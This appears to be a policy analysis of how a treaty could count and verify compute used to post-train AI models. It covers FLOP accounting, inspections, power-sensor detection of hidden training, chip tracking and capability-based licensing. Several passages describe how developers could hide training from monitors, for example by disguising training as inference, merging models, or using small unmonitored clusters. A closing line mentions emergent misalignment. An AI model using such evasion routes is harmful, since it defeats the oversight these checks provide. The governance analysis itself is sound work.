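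Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on such data, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The European Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. A developer could therefore remove this compute from the total by publishing the data. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, since it resembles text written by people and auditors would struggle to identify it or the model that produced it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Recital 111 of the EU AI Act.

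Rules for counting compute differ most on whether to include the training of the teacher, the model that generates a student model's training examples. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and generating its examples took at least another 3 × 10^20. Casper and colleagues would also count the teacher's training, which brings the total above 3 × 10^24. If an outside company trained an identical student on the published teacher, Casper and colleagues would exempt the teacher's training because the teacher is an open resource. Their exemption doesn't cover a developer's own releases for the first six months, so DeepSeek couldn't use it immediately. Two identical models could therefore have totals that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. That difference is reasonable if the rule is meant to measure how much a company has invested in AI, but it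 makes little sense if the rule is meant to cap how far anyone may modify a model.

A developer often tries several learning rates or other settings (hyperparameters) and keeps the best result. Suppose eight trial runs take 2 × 10^22 FLOP each. The search takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, but only 2 × 10^22 of that goes into the final model. Scher and colleagues count a large search that updates parameters as a training run. They don't define "large", but if this search qualified, it would be illegal. The Frontier Model Forum would count only the winning run.

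The Commission excludes from the compute count experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. It's unclear whether that exclusion covers an automated search, in which software picks the best setting without a person having to learn from the results.

**Safety training.** Casper and colleagues exempt work that only reduces risk, so that a compute limit doesn't discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also add capability, and it's often hard to tell the two apart. A developer close to the limit would have a strong reason to describe more of its training as safety work.

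**Recomputation.** To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again during the backward pass. Redoing the whole forward pass raises the compute from six to eight FLOP per parameter per token. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out these extra operations because they don't improve the model. Article II of MIRI's draft has no such exemption. Including them would raise the compute for the updates in the example from 6.7 to 9.0 × 10^22 FLOP, so two developers could produce the same model and report different totals because one had less memory.

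### Numerical precision

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Halving this precision typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation once, whatever its precision. According to Erben and colleagues, models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits, which supports this approach.

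MIRI's draft counts compute as the higher of the actual number of operations and their 16-bit equivalent. It doesn't give a conversion rate, but its formula for chip speed weights each operation by its number of bits. By that measure, an 8-bit operation would count as half a 16-bit operation, and a 32-bit operation would count as two.

| Run | Actual operations | 16-bit equivalent | MIRI's count | EU count |
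|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 32-bit | 0.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.6 × 10^23 |

MIRI's rule does not reduce the count for low-precision training, and it doubles the count for 32-bit training. The doubling has little to do with capability, but it would affect few developers because most large training runs already use 16 bits or fewer.

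Hardware estimates need a separate peak speed for each numerical precision used. If a developer generates rollouts in 8-bit and updates the model in 16-bit, applying the 16-bit speed to both stages would halve the estimate for generation. When chips run both stages at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the lowest precision, which may overestimate the total but won't underestimate it.

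Very low precision could allow much more training under a compute cap. BitNet models store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this might reduce the training formula from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND, in which case 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 9 trillion tokens instead of 240 billion. But they derived the figure from energy use, and an addition counts as one operation however little energy it takes. Removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would only halve the count. MIRI's draft refers to "mathematical operations", which should include these additions, so counting them directly would be safer than using the energy-based figure.

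### Adding up changes by several developers

When several developers modify a model in turn, a limit can apply to each developer or to the model. If it applies to each developer, every company in a chain can add 9 × 10^22 FLOP, with no limit on the total. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as one developer. This would stop a company from getting around the limit by splitting a project with its subsidiaries, but it would not stop unrelated developers from doing so by building on each other's published work.

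It makes more sense to attach the total to a model's parameters. The total would include all the compute used to train the current parameters since a fixed starting date, whoever did the training. For an older model, that date would be when the treaty took effect. The count would restart only when someone trained a new model from random parameters, which would be subject to the limit for new models.

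Suppose a university adds 6 × 10^22 FLOP to an open-weight model. Two companies separately download the result, and each adds 3 × 10^22. Each company's model then has a total of 9 × 10^22 FLOP of added compute, which is legal. Neither company can add much more to its model, but either could start again from the original model with the full allowance.

If someone then averages the companies' two models, the university's training should count only once:

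6 × 10^22 + 3 × 10^22 + 3 × 10^22 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Erben and colleagues recommend this method for merged models, and the Commission also counts the compute behind merged or inherited parameters. Under this method, someone who averaged ten copies, each trained to just below MIRI's limit, would exceed that limit. But when a developer combines existing models into a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest one, and they accept that developers could use this to hide compute. Under a cap that used this rule, the owner of the ten copies could stay within the limit by combining them this way instead of averaging them.

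To calculate these totals, each developer would need to record:

- which model the training started from, identified by a digital fingerprint of its parameters;
- the fingerprint of the result;
- the number of tokens generated and trained on, and the number of active parameters;
- the chips, hours, precision and utilisation;
- any other models that supplied data or scores.

Epoch AI's database shows how the totals could work. It includes the compute used to train any pre-trained components and lists fine-tuning compute separately, so users can see how much went into the original model and how much was added later. But the database covers notable models, and a treaty would have to track ordinary ones too, because changes too small to need approval can still add up to more than the limit. It also wouldn't be enough for developers to report only the best variant of each base model every six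 months, as the Frontier Model Forum wants, because someone could download an unreported variant and keep training it.

### Models that keep learning

Erben and colleagues warn that because some developers update their models continually, it is increasingly unclear what counts as a single training run. Suppose a company trains its model on new data every week, using 2 × 10^21 FLOP each time. Sixteen H100s could do that at about 21% utilisation, so under MIRI's draft the company wouldn't need a monitored facility. If each week counts as a separate run, the company never comes near a threshold, but if the weeks are added together, its total passes 10^22 FLOP in the sixth week and 10^23 after 50 weeks.

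A regulator could count only the compute used in the last twelve months. A company could then keep training a model indefinitely if it slightly reduced its weekly training, and over ten years it could add almost 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as MIRI would allow for a new model. A total that never resets would prevent this, but the company would eventually have to stop training the model or return to an earlier version of it. It could still update the model's knowledge by giving it access to new documents, since that doesn't change the parameters.

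Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, which poorly fits a model that learns while people use it. The Commission deals with this by counting later training by the same provider as part of the model's lifecycle.

Training on customers' conversations is also hard to account for, because the model's replies were generated to serve customers but also work as rollouts. Counting all the compute used to serve customers would quickly push any popular product over the limit, while counting none of it would let companies with many customers generate training data outside the cap. It would be reasonable to count only the compute used for conversations that a company trains on, though this treats them more leniently than rollouts generated for training.

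### A minimum definition

A workable limit needs at least the six rules below. They favour coverage where evasion would be easy and simplicity elsewhere.

| Question | Possible rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations count? | All updates and all rollouts, including discarded ones, plus running any scoring or reference model | Developers have to log generation and scoring, and the example run would have to shrink by at least a tenth |
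| Do other models count? | Yes for data they generate for the run, but not for their own training | Distillation remains a cheap way to copy a stronger model |
| Do failed runs count? | No, but a search counts as one run | Inspectors have to decide which runs belong to the same search |
| How does precision affect the count? | Every operation counts once | Hardware estimates need a separate record for each precision |
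| Whose total is it? | It follows the parameters from a fixed date, with no restart for a new owner or session | Anyone who publishes a modified model has to pass on its record |
| What if the estimate is uncertain? | The top of the range has to be below the limit | With a 30% margin, developers lose nearly a quarter of their allowance |

The rule for deciding whose compute total counts would affect the most people, because it covers modifications far too small to need approval. Exempting anything under 10^20 FLOP would remove most of the record-keeping burden. The s1 run, at 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, would need no record, and someone would have to combine at least a thousand exempt runs to reach the limit.

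## How inspectors could check a post-training limit

A record of each developer's compute use is only useful if somebody can check it. Scher and colleagues want governments to make these records checkable by controlling AI chips. Article V of their draft treaty gives governments 120 days to move every cluster faster than 16 H100s into a facility declared to the treaty's technical agency. The agency gets a list of the chips every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves them. Article VII lets inspectors monitor what the chips do. Smaller clusters can stay where they are without monitoring, but the limits on training still apply to their owners.

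### How quickly a cluster reaches the limit

The draft's calculations assume that chips work in 8-bit precision at 50% utilisation, which it calls "realistic but optimistic". An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so at half its maximum speed it performs about 990 trillion operations a second. For 16 chips:

10^23 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 seconds, or 73 days

The table gives the time that other clusters would take at the same rate.

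| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (needs approval) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Reinforcement learning usually takes longer because it uses the chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation and 16-bit precision, all the times in the table would be ten times as long. Sixteen chips would then need two years to reach the post-training limit, but 1,000 chips would need only 12 days.

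The notes to Article V justify the 16-chip allowance using only the lowest and highest thresholds. According to the notes, people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips, but 10^24 would be "somewhat impractical" because two years is a long time to keep an illegal project going. The notes don't mention the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which 16 chips could reach in 73 days. That is an ordinary length for a project, so the allowance does much less to protect this limit. The allowance would have to fall to 1.6 H100s for 10^23 FLOP to take two years. The draft discusses lowering it to eight, which would make the run take about five months.

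Someone also willing to break the hardware rule would need far fewer chips to exceed the post-training limit than the training limit. Finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days takes about 390 H100s, which would cost around $12 million at the price in the draft. A run of 10^23 FLOP in the same time takes 39, which would cost around $1.2 million. Chip tracking is therefore less likely to catch illegal post-training, because it works best when a project needs so many chips that somebody notices them.

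### Checking a run that the developer has declared

The table lists the main methods that Article VII would allow at a declared site.

| Method | What it could establish about a post-training run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the operator | The base model, training method and planned compute, if the declaration is true | Usable now |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are present and when they are on | Usable now |
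| Power sensors | Whether chips seem to be training, or doing something undeclared | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Limits on network speed | Nothing directly, but they could keep chips from training together | Proposed, with important details unsettled |
| Rerunning sampled work | Whether the chips did what the operator declared | Early research |
| Shutdown | That no run is taking place | Usable now |

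Inspectors and cameras have the longest track record of any verification method. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. At an AI data centre, cameras could show whether anyone had added or removed chips, but not what the chips were calculating.

Counting chips gives inspectors one reliable way to enforce a post-training limit of 10^23 operations. An H100 at full 8-bit speed would take about 14,000 hours to perform that many, so a project that gets no more than 14,000 chip-hours can't exceed the limit, whatever software it runs. But this cap would also stop many legal projects, because real training never reaches full speed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 chip-hours, seven times the cap, yet probably used well under 10^23 operations. To permit a run like that, inspectors need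 evidence of what the chips did.

Inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of the training. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, compares this to cryptocurrency mining, where finding a valid answer takes a lot of computation but checking it takes very little. During training, the developer would save copies of the model and log the data used between them. Inspectors would repeat a few short, randomly chosen stretches on their own chips and compare the results. For a post-training run, this could confirm the base model, the training method and the number of tokens, which is most of what inspectors need to calculate the run's FLOP.

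The method isn't ready for use between rival governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, says this kind of proof of training still requires research and development. Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove what it ran without showing inspectors the model or the data, but so far such proofs are very slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which proving a single use of a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100.

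Inspectors who rerun a computation also have to decide how closely the results must match. Chips round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order of the calculations, so an honest rerun may give a slightly different answer. A dishonest operator could blame any mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that inspectors can reproduce the results of modern inference software exactly if they know certain details of how the original computation ran. This finding applies to generating rollouts in reinforcement learning, but not to updating the model.

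### Finding undeclared training at a declared site

Inspectors also have to make sure that a site that claims only to serve customers isn't training models. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP makes this hard because it is a tiny fraction of what a large site can compute. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a run of that size spread over 30 days would use the equivalent of 39 chips, or about 0.4% of the site.

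Suppose the operator had declared those 0.4% of its computations as inference. If inspectors reran 750 randomly chosen pieces of declared work, their chance of catching at least one false declaration would be 1 − 0.996^750, or about 95%. If each check covered one minute of one chip's work, all 750 would take less than 13 chip-hours. Sampling therefore takes little compute, but it can show only that the declared work is genuine, not that the operator's logs include everything the chips did. Nuclear inspectors check both, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, and to check completeness they need evidence that doesn't come from the operator.

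A chip's power use is one possible source of evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models in training and in use, along with 25 non-AI workloads. Their software sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training is a brief change in power use at the end of each step, when the training software adjusts the model's parameters. The recordings included full fine-tuning and LoRA, so the result applies directly to two common kinds of post-training.

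Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule. The disguises made training 28% to 69% slower, depending on the model and the disguise. The researchers used an external sensor because an operator who controls the chip's software could falsify the chip's own readings.

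Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach on the same type of chip. He trained software to recognize declared work and flag anything else, so inspectors wouldn't have to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited training. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy site is still uncertain.

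For this approach to work, inspectors need a reference recording for every kind of work the site does, and they have to be sure that the chip was doing only declared work when they made each one. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the models a treaty would cover.

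Both methods need a sensor on every chip. A single meter on the cable into the building would be simpler, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in a simulation. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the simulated meter detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute observations. However, the meter still detected 87% of those runs within a day, and the disguised runs needed about 93% more compute for the model to learn as much.

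These results support MIRI's limit on new models more than its limit on post-training. The meter was tested on detecting one dominant run that used 90% of the AI chips' power. Kimpson and colleagues treated smaller training and fine-tuning runs as harmless background, and included four of each in the simulated innocent sites. If such a site had 10,000 H100s, each background fine-tuning run would use as much power as about 125 of them. At the draft's rate, 125 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in nine days. A run that breaks the post-training limit could therefore look just like one of these background runs.

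Measuring total energy use might help close this gap, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines how well inspectors can use power readings to estimate the most computation that could be hidden. According to Kimpson, this estimate becomes much tighter when inspectors can also rerun the declared work. They could then subtract the energy that work needs and investigate what used the rest.

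### Why reinforcement learning is hard to recognise

Scher and colleagues hope that slow connections between chips will allow inference but prevent training. Scher explains that in a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and exchange their adjustments to the parameters after every step. One set of adjustments for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Sending it would take 45 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits a second, the speed the draft uses in its definition of a cluster, so a step that normally takes a few seconds would take many times longer. Inference would hardly slow down, because each group can run its own copy of the model and send out only its answers, which are small text files.

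Reinforcement learning involves both training a model and running it. Updating the model is ordinary training and needs fast connections. But the chips that generate rollouts run the model much as they would for customers, and they send back text. They also need a new copy of the parameters from time to time, which in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training was about every 18 minutes, after each round of answers. At that pace, a link that takes 45 seconds to deliver each copy would slow generation by only a few per cent. A network limit could therefore stop poorly connected chips from updating the model, but it would barely restrict generation.

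Power sensors have a similar problem. Generation has no backward pass and doesn't adjust parameters, so it lacks the feature that makes training easiest to recognise. It also takes up most of the chips' time, about two-thirds of the chip-hours in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors who counted only the chips that seemed to be training would estimate 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP and conclude that the run was legal.

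None of the three power studies tested reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often inspectors would mistake it for inference. Inspectors couldn't rely on numerical precision to distinguish the two either. Some people expect training to need higher precision than inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the difference too unreliable, because developers already train large models in 8-bit.

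Checking whether the parameters change is more promising. A chip that serves a finished model keeps the same parameters while that model is in use, but a chip that generates rollouts keeps getting new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that a way to monitor such changes in memory was less than three years away. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of answers. If a site declares that it is running a particular published model, they can run that model on the same prompts, and answers from a modified version should soon stop matching. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that a computation used the declared parameters, which seems easier than deciding whether it was training.

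Training across distant sites could make network limits even less useful. Scher asked in his talk whether such limits would work if people got better at this kind of training, and left the question open. Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the trends that will make compute thresholds harder to enforce. Reinforcement learning is well suited to distributed training because much of the work needs little communication. Article VIII of the draft is meant to slow these developments by restricting research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

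### Switching the chips off

If inspectors can't get enough assurance by other means, Article VII requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect declared sites to be controllable largely because someone can always cut the power when every chip is in a known building.

This makes the limit enforceable at declared sites, but enforcing it could be very disruptive. Suppose inspectors at a large commercial site can't tell whether 0.4% of its work is inference or the generation of rollouts. Switching everything off would protect the limit but cut off the site's customers, even though MIRI designed the monitoring to let people keep using existing models. Inspectors would face heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence, and they would face this choice more often if the other methods were less reliable.

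On-chip controls might eventually give inspectors better options. The draft cites an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and it suggests that governments could fit them to existing chips in another one to two years. For now, according to the draft, verification would probably require either that inspectors be on site continuously or that the chips be off. The draft also allows less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military facilities, so inspectors might know least about the best-resourced operators.

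### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these methods depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how hard it is to find undeclared sites and concluded that detection is mostly feasible down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and becomes much harder below that. The table compares their findings with MIRI's own assessment in the notes to Article V.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What Koopmanschap and Barten found | MIRI's assessment |
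|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to conceal | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Probably fairly easy to find |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no distinctive outside features | May become quite difficult below this size |

Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones, mainly because of their cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size, while a smaller site can use ordinary commercial units. Electricity records also make large sites easier to identify. Only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, but a site that uses 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

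The figure of 10,000 could be too high or too low. It rests on a single open-source study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the data they used, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could also be traced, but that would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They didn't consider gaming chips or other consumer hardware.

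A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the post-training limit in under three hours, and MIRI's limit for new models in little more than a day. The smallest detectable sites are therefore hundreds of times larger than a violation requires. The detection threshold can protect against much bigger projects. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take 10,000 H100s 19 months.

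The draft therefore depends more on knowing who owns the chips than on spotting hidden sites. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few factories make them. Scher estimates that about three produce the main processors, though he calls this speculative. AI chips usually last only a few years, so any missed in the first count would gradually matter less. In the early years, governments would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections when one country suspects another. MIRI admits that the 16-chip rule will probably be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

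At a declared site, inspectors could confirm the number of chips now. Within a few years, they could perhaps also confirm that a run used the declared model and stayed below 10^23 FLOP. Outside declared sites, they couldn't rule out a run of that size. Someone could complete one in 73 days on 16 chips that the treaty allows them to keep, and the model itself would be the only evidence for inspectors to find.

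### Deterring and slowing large developers

A limit can still be useful if some people get away with breaking it. According to the notes to Article II, restricting unmonitored chips is meant to make illegal training "infeasibly slow". It would do so for the largest projects, but not for a run just over the post-training limit. The biggest companies seem to have used about 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. At the draft's rate, that would take 16 chips 20 years, 100 chips about three years and 1,000 chips nearly four months. It would take even longer in practice because chip utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning.

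Developers also need many trial runs before a large one works. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how reinforcement learning improves with compute. The same experiments would have taken almost three years on 16 of their chips. Developers might be able to copy a known method on a small hidden cluster, but they would have difficulty inventing a new one there.

Large companies also have more to lose, so even a modest chance of discovery might deter one that could lose access to its chips. Scher expects most owners of big clusters to be companies that mostly obey the law, and employees could report those that don't. Disguising a run from the power sensors would make it slower or less effective, and a company that wanted to sell the model would have to explain where its new abilities came from.

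These arguments are weaker for a government that wants the model for its own use, or for a small group that needs only one run. Past treaties have dealt with hard-to-check activities in two ways. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons without formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as notoriously violated. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were too hard to detect. MIRI's draft follows the test ban treaty in leaving clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored, but its ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP still applies to them.

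## Rules triggered by capability, method or access instead of compute

A compute limit is hard to enforce on small unmonitored clusters, and it permits effective modifications that use little compute, such as s1. Both cases could fall under rules that depend instead on what the modified model can do, how the developer trained it or who has access to its parameters. The table lists the main designs.

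| What triggers the rule | Who decides | Main evidence | Relation to a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model becomes more capable | A licensing authority | Forecasts before training, tests afterwards | Could replace a cap if forecasts were reliable |
| The model behaves differently from the original | A regulator | Tests of both versions | Can't prevent a run, because the tests come after it |
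| The change creates a serious new risk | The modifier, then a regulator or court | A risk assessment | Covers changes below the compute threshold |
| Training uses an unapproved technique | Treaty inspectors | The training code | Keeps the cap from weakening |
| Someone wants access to the parameters | Whoever holds them, or a government | Records of who has copies | Leaves fewer people for the cap to restrain |

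### Licences for more capable models

Miotti and colleagues propose a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable. A policy brief from ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, describes an application licence for developers who build on an already licensed model. The licence is meant to keep modifications, particularly those that enhance capabilities, within the safety rules. Some applications would be approved automatically. Cloud companies and data centres faster than 10^17 FLOP/s would need a separate compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. That speed is about that of 100 H100s, so the compute licence wouldn't cover someone who fine-tunes a model on 16 chips of their own.

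Modifiers have to judge before training whether the result will be more capable, because that determines whether they need a licence. The easiest guide is their own aim. Muennighoff and colleagues chose training examples to make s1 better at reasoning, so they had good reason to expect the improvement. But almost everyone who fine-tunes a model wants it to get better at something, so a licensing authority would have to specify which improvements count.

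An authority could borrow a list of abilities to regulate from AI companies' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a review of these policies, found that they set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously and automating AI research. Under a rule based on such a list, a security firm that trains a model to break into networks would need a licence, but a shop that trains one on its returns policy wouldn't.

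However, a rule based on a developer's aims doesn't cover the side effects of training, and forecasts of training results are weak. Khatri and colleagues could predict the final result of a reinforcement-learning run, but only on one kind of problem and only after completing half the run. This is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute, although they would have preferred to limit capability.

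A workable licence would therefore have to be granted in stages. The modifier would declare the intended abilities, train for a while, test the model and ask the authority for permission to continue. MIRI's objection that a test might come too late is weaker for a small modification of a well-studied model than for a new model, since frequent tests could catch a gradual change early. The objection is still serious if the modifier can keep the partly trained model after being refused permission.

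The tests also have to bring out what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-game scores depended heavily on the harness, so an examiner using a weaker one would have badly underestimated the model. A modifier who wants to avoid a licence has an incentive to choose the weaker harness.

Some governments define the threshold by comparison with other models. A 2026 US framework covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The framework is nominally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the emerging system de facto licensing because the government had already used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models.

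The EU's AI Act also refers to the most advanced models, and Hacker and Holweg identify a problem with this kind of relative definition. If regulators keep updating the comparison, a model is no longer covered once better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous. Someone could then modify an open-weight model until it matched the best models of two years earlier and still fall outside the rule. Hacker and Holweg propose fixing the standard at roughly the level of the best models in August 2024, when the Act took effect.

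A capability licence covers only people who apply for it, so it works best alongside a compute cap, which limits how much training those who don't apply can do before their chip use is noticed.

### Measuring how far a model has changed

A modification can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that downstream developers can add risk by improving a model's capabilities or by weakening its safety features, and that this can undermine rules that apply only to the original developer. Regulators could check for both changes by comparing the modified model's behaviour with the original's.

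*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) suggests ways to do this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to help decide when a modified model counts as a new one under the AI Act. The Commission currently uses its one-third compute rule to decide this.

Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult a task it can handle. The distance between the original and the modified model is the sum of the changes:

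distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

Suppose one modification raises all four scores by 0.3 and another raises a single score by 1.2. Both have a distance of 1.2. An alternative discussed in the study uses only the largest change, which would be 0.3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. That would suit a regulator worried about a sharp rise in one ability.

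Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. If three companies each move a model by 0.5 in the same direction, the final model is 1.5 from the original. A regulator who compares the two would therefore notice a chain of small changes that the one-third rule misses. But the sum treats gains and losses alike, so a model that has forgotten a lot could count as new just as easily as one that has learned a lot.

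The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would choose the same answer. CAPA is 1 if the two models always agree with complete confidence, and 0 if they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, but a simpler version uses only the chosen answers.

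Take a test with four options per question, on which the original model gets 60% right. After fine-tuning, it gets 80% right, and every changed answer is a correction. The two versions give the same answer to 80% of the questions:

- expected agreement: 0.6 × 0.8 + (0.4 × 0.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.51;
- CAPA: (0.80 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.59.

A different modification might leave the model's accuracy at 60% but make its answers agree with the original's only as often as chance would predict, giving a CAPA of 0. A regulator who treated any model with a CAPA below 0.5 as new would catch this second modification, which added no accuracy, but miss the first, which added 20 percentage points.

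Pacchiardi and colleagues say that the capability profile picks up broad changes but not a model that gets better at only a few specific tasks. They accept this weakness because the AI Act is concerned with general-purpose models. But a few specific tasks may matter most to someone worried about biological weapons. A regulator could check for changes in those tasks by using CAPA on a set of biology questions, if the questions covered the right tasks.

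Both measures may miss a model that has only become more willing to help with harmful requests. The study notes that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same. It suggests adding a profile of those tendencies but leaves the details to future work.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so the choice depends on the law's purpose. It would also help to know how many existing models each threshold would cover, but they didn't have that data. CAPA scores depend heavily on which benchmark the regulator uses. The same model can also answer a question differently on two occasions, so the threshold has to allow for random variation.

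Testing every modified model would be slow, so the study also considers proxies that are easier to measure: the cost of the modification, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and the size of the change to the parameters. Nobody yet knows how well these predict changes in behaviour. The relationship probably differs between training methods, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Compute predicted results poorly in the s1 experiments, where runs of similar size had very different results.

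The study proposes testing each common method separately. Researchers would modify several models by varying amounts and measure how much their capabilities change. For quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, they might compare 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit versions. If a proxy predicted the change well enough, regulators could base a threshold on it. Compute might be a good proxy for some kinds of reinforcement learning but useless for fine-tuning on selected examples. A cap could then have different limits for different methods, each based on the test results.

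For now, these tests can classify a finished model but can't predict the effects of a planned modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

### Compute or consequences

Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test tries to keep the clarity of a compute threshold while catching dangerous changes below it. They call it compute and consequence scanning. A modifier takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act if either of these is true, unless there is extensive evidence to the contrary:

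- the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute;
- a structured assessment finds that the modification creates a major risk.

The assessment borrows from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank each by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A company that fine-tunes a model on well-curated machinery data would usually find nothing serious and remain an ordinary user, but one that fine-tunes a model on hate speech would become a provider, however little compute it used.

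The test also covers changes that involve no training, which a FLOP limit on post-training would not cover. In Hacker and Holweg's example, letting a model look up documents in an ordinary company archive before answering raises no major concern, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Someone could also become a provider by giving a model a written instruction to produce deceptive answers.

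They considered two simpler rules and rejected both. The first would treat every instance of fine-tuning as substantial until tests show otherwise. This would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many small companies couldn't carry out the tests. The second would treat small modifications as harmless by default. It would be easy to apply but technically wrong, because even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in ways that have little to do with the training examples.

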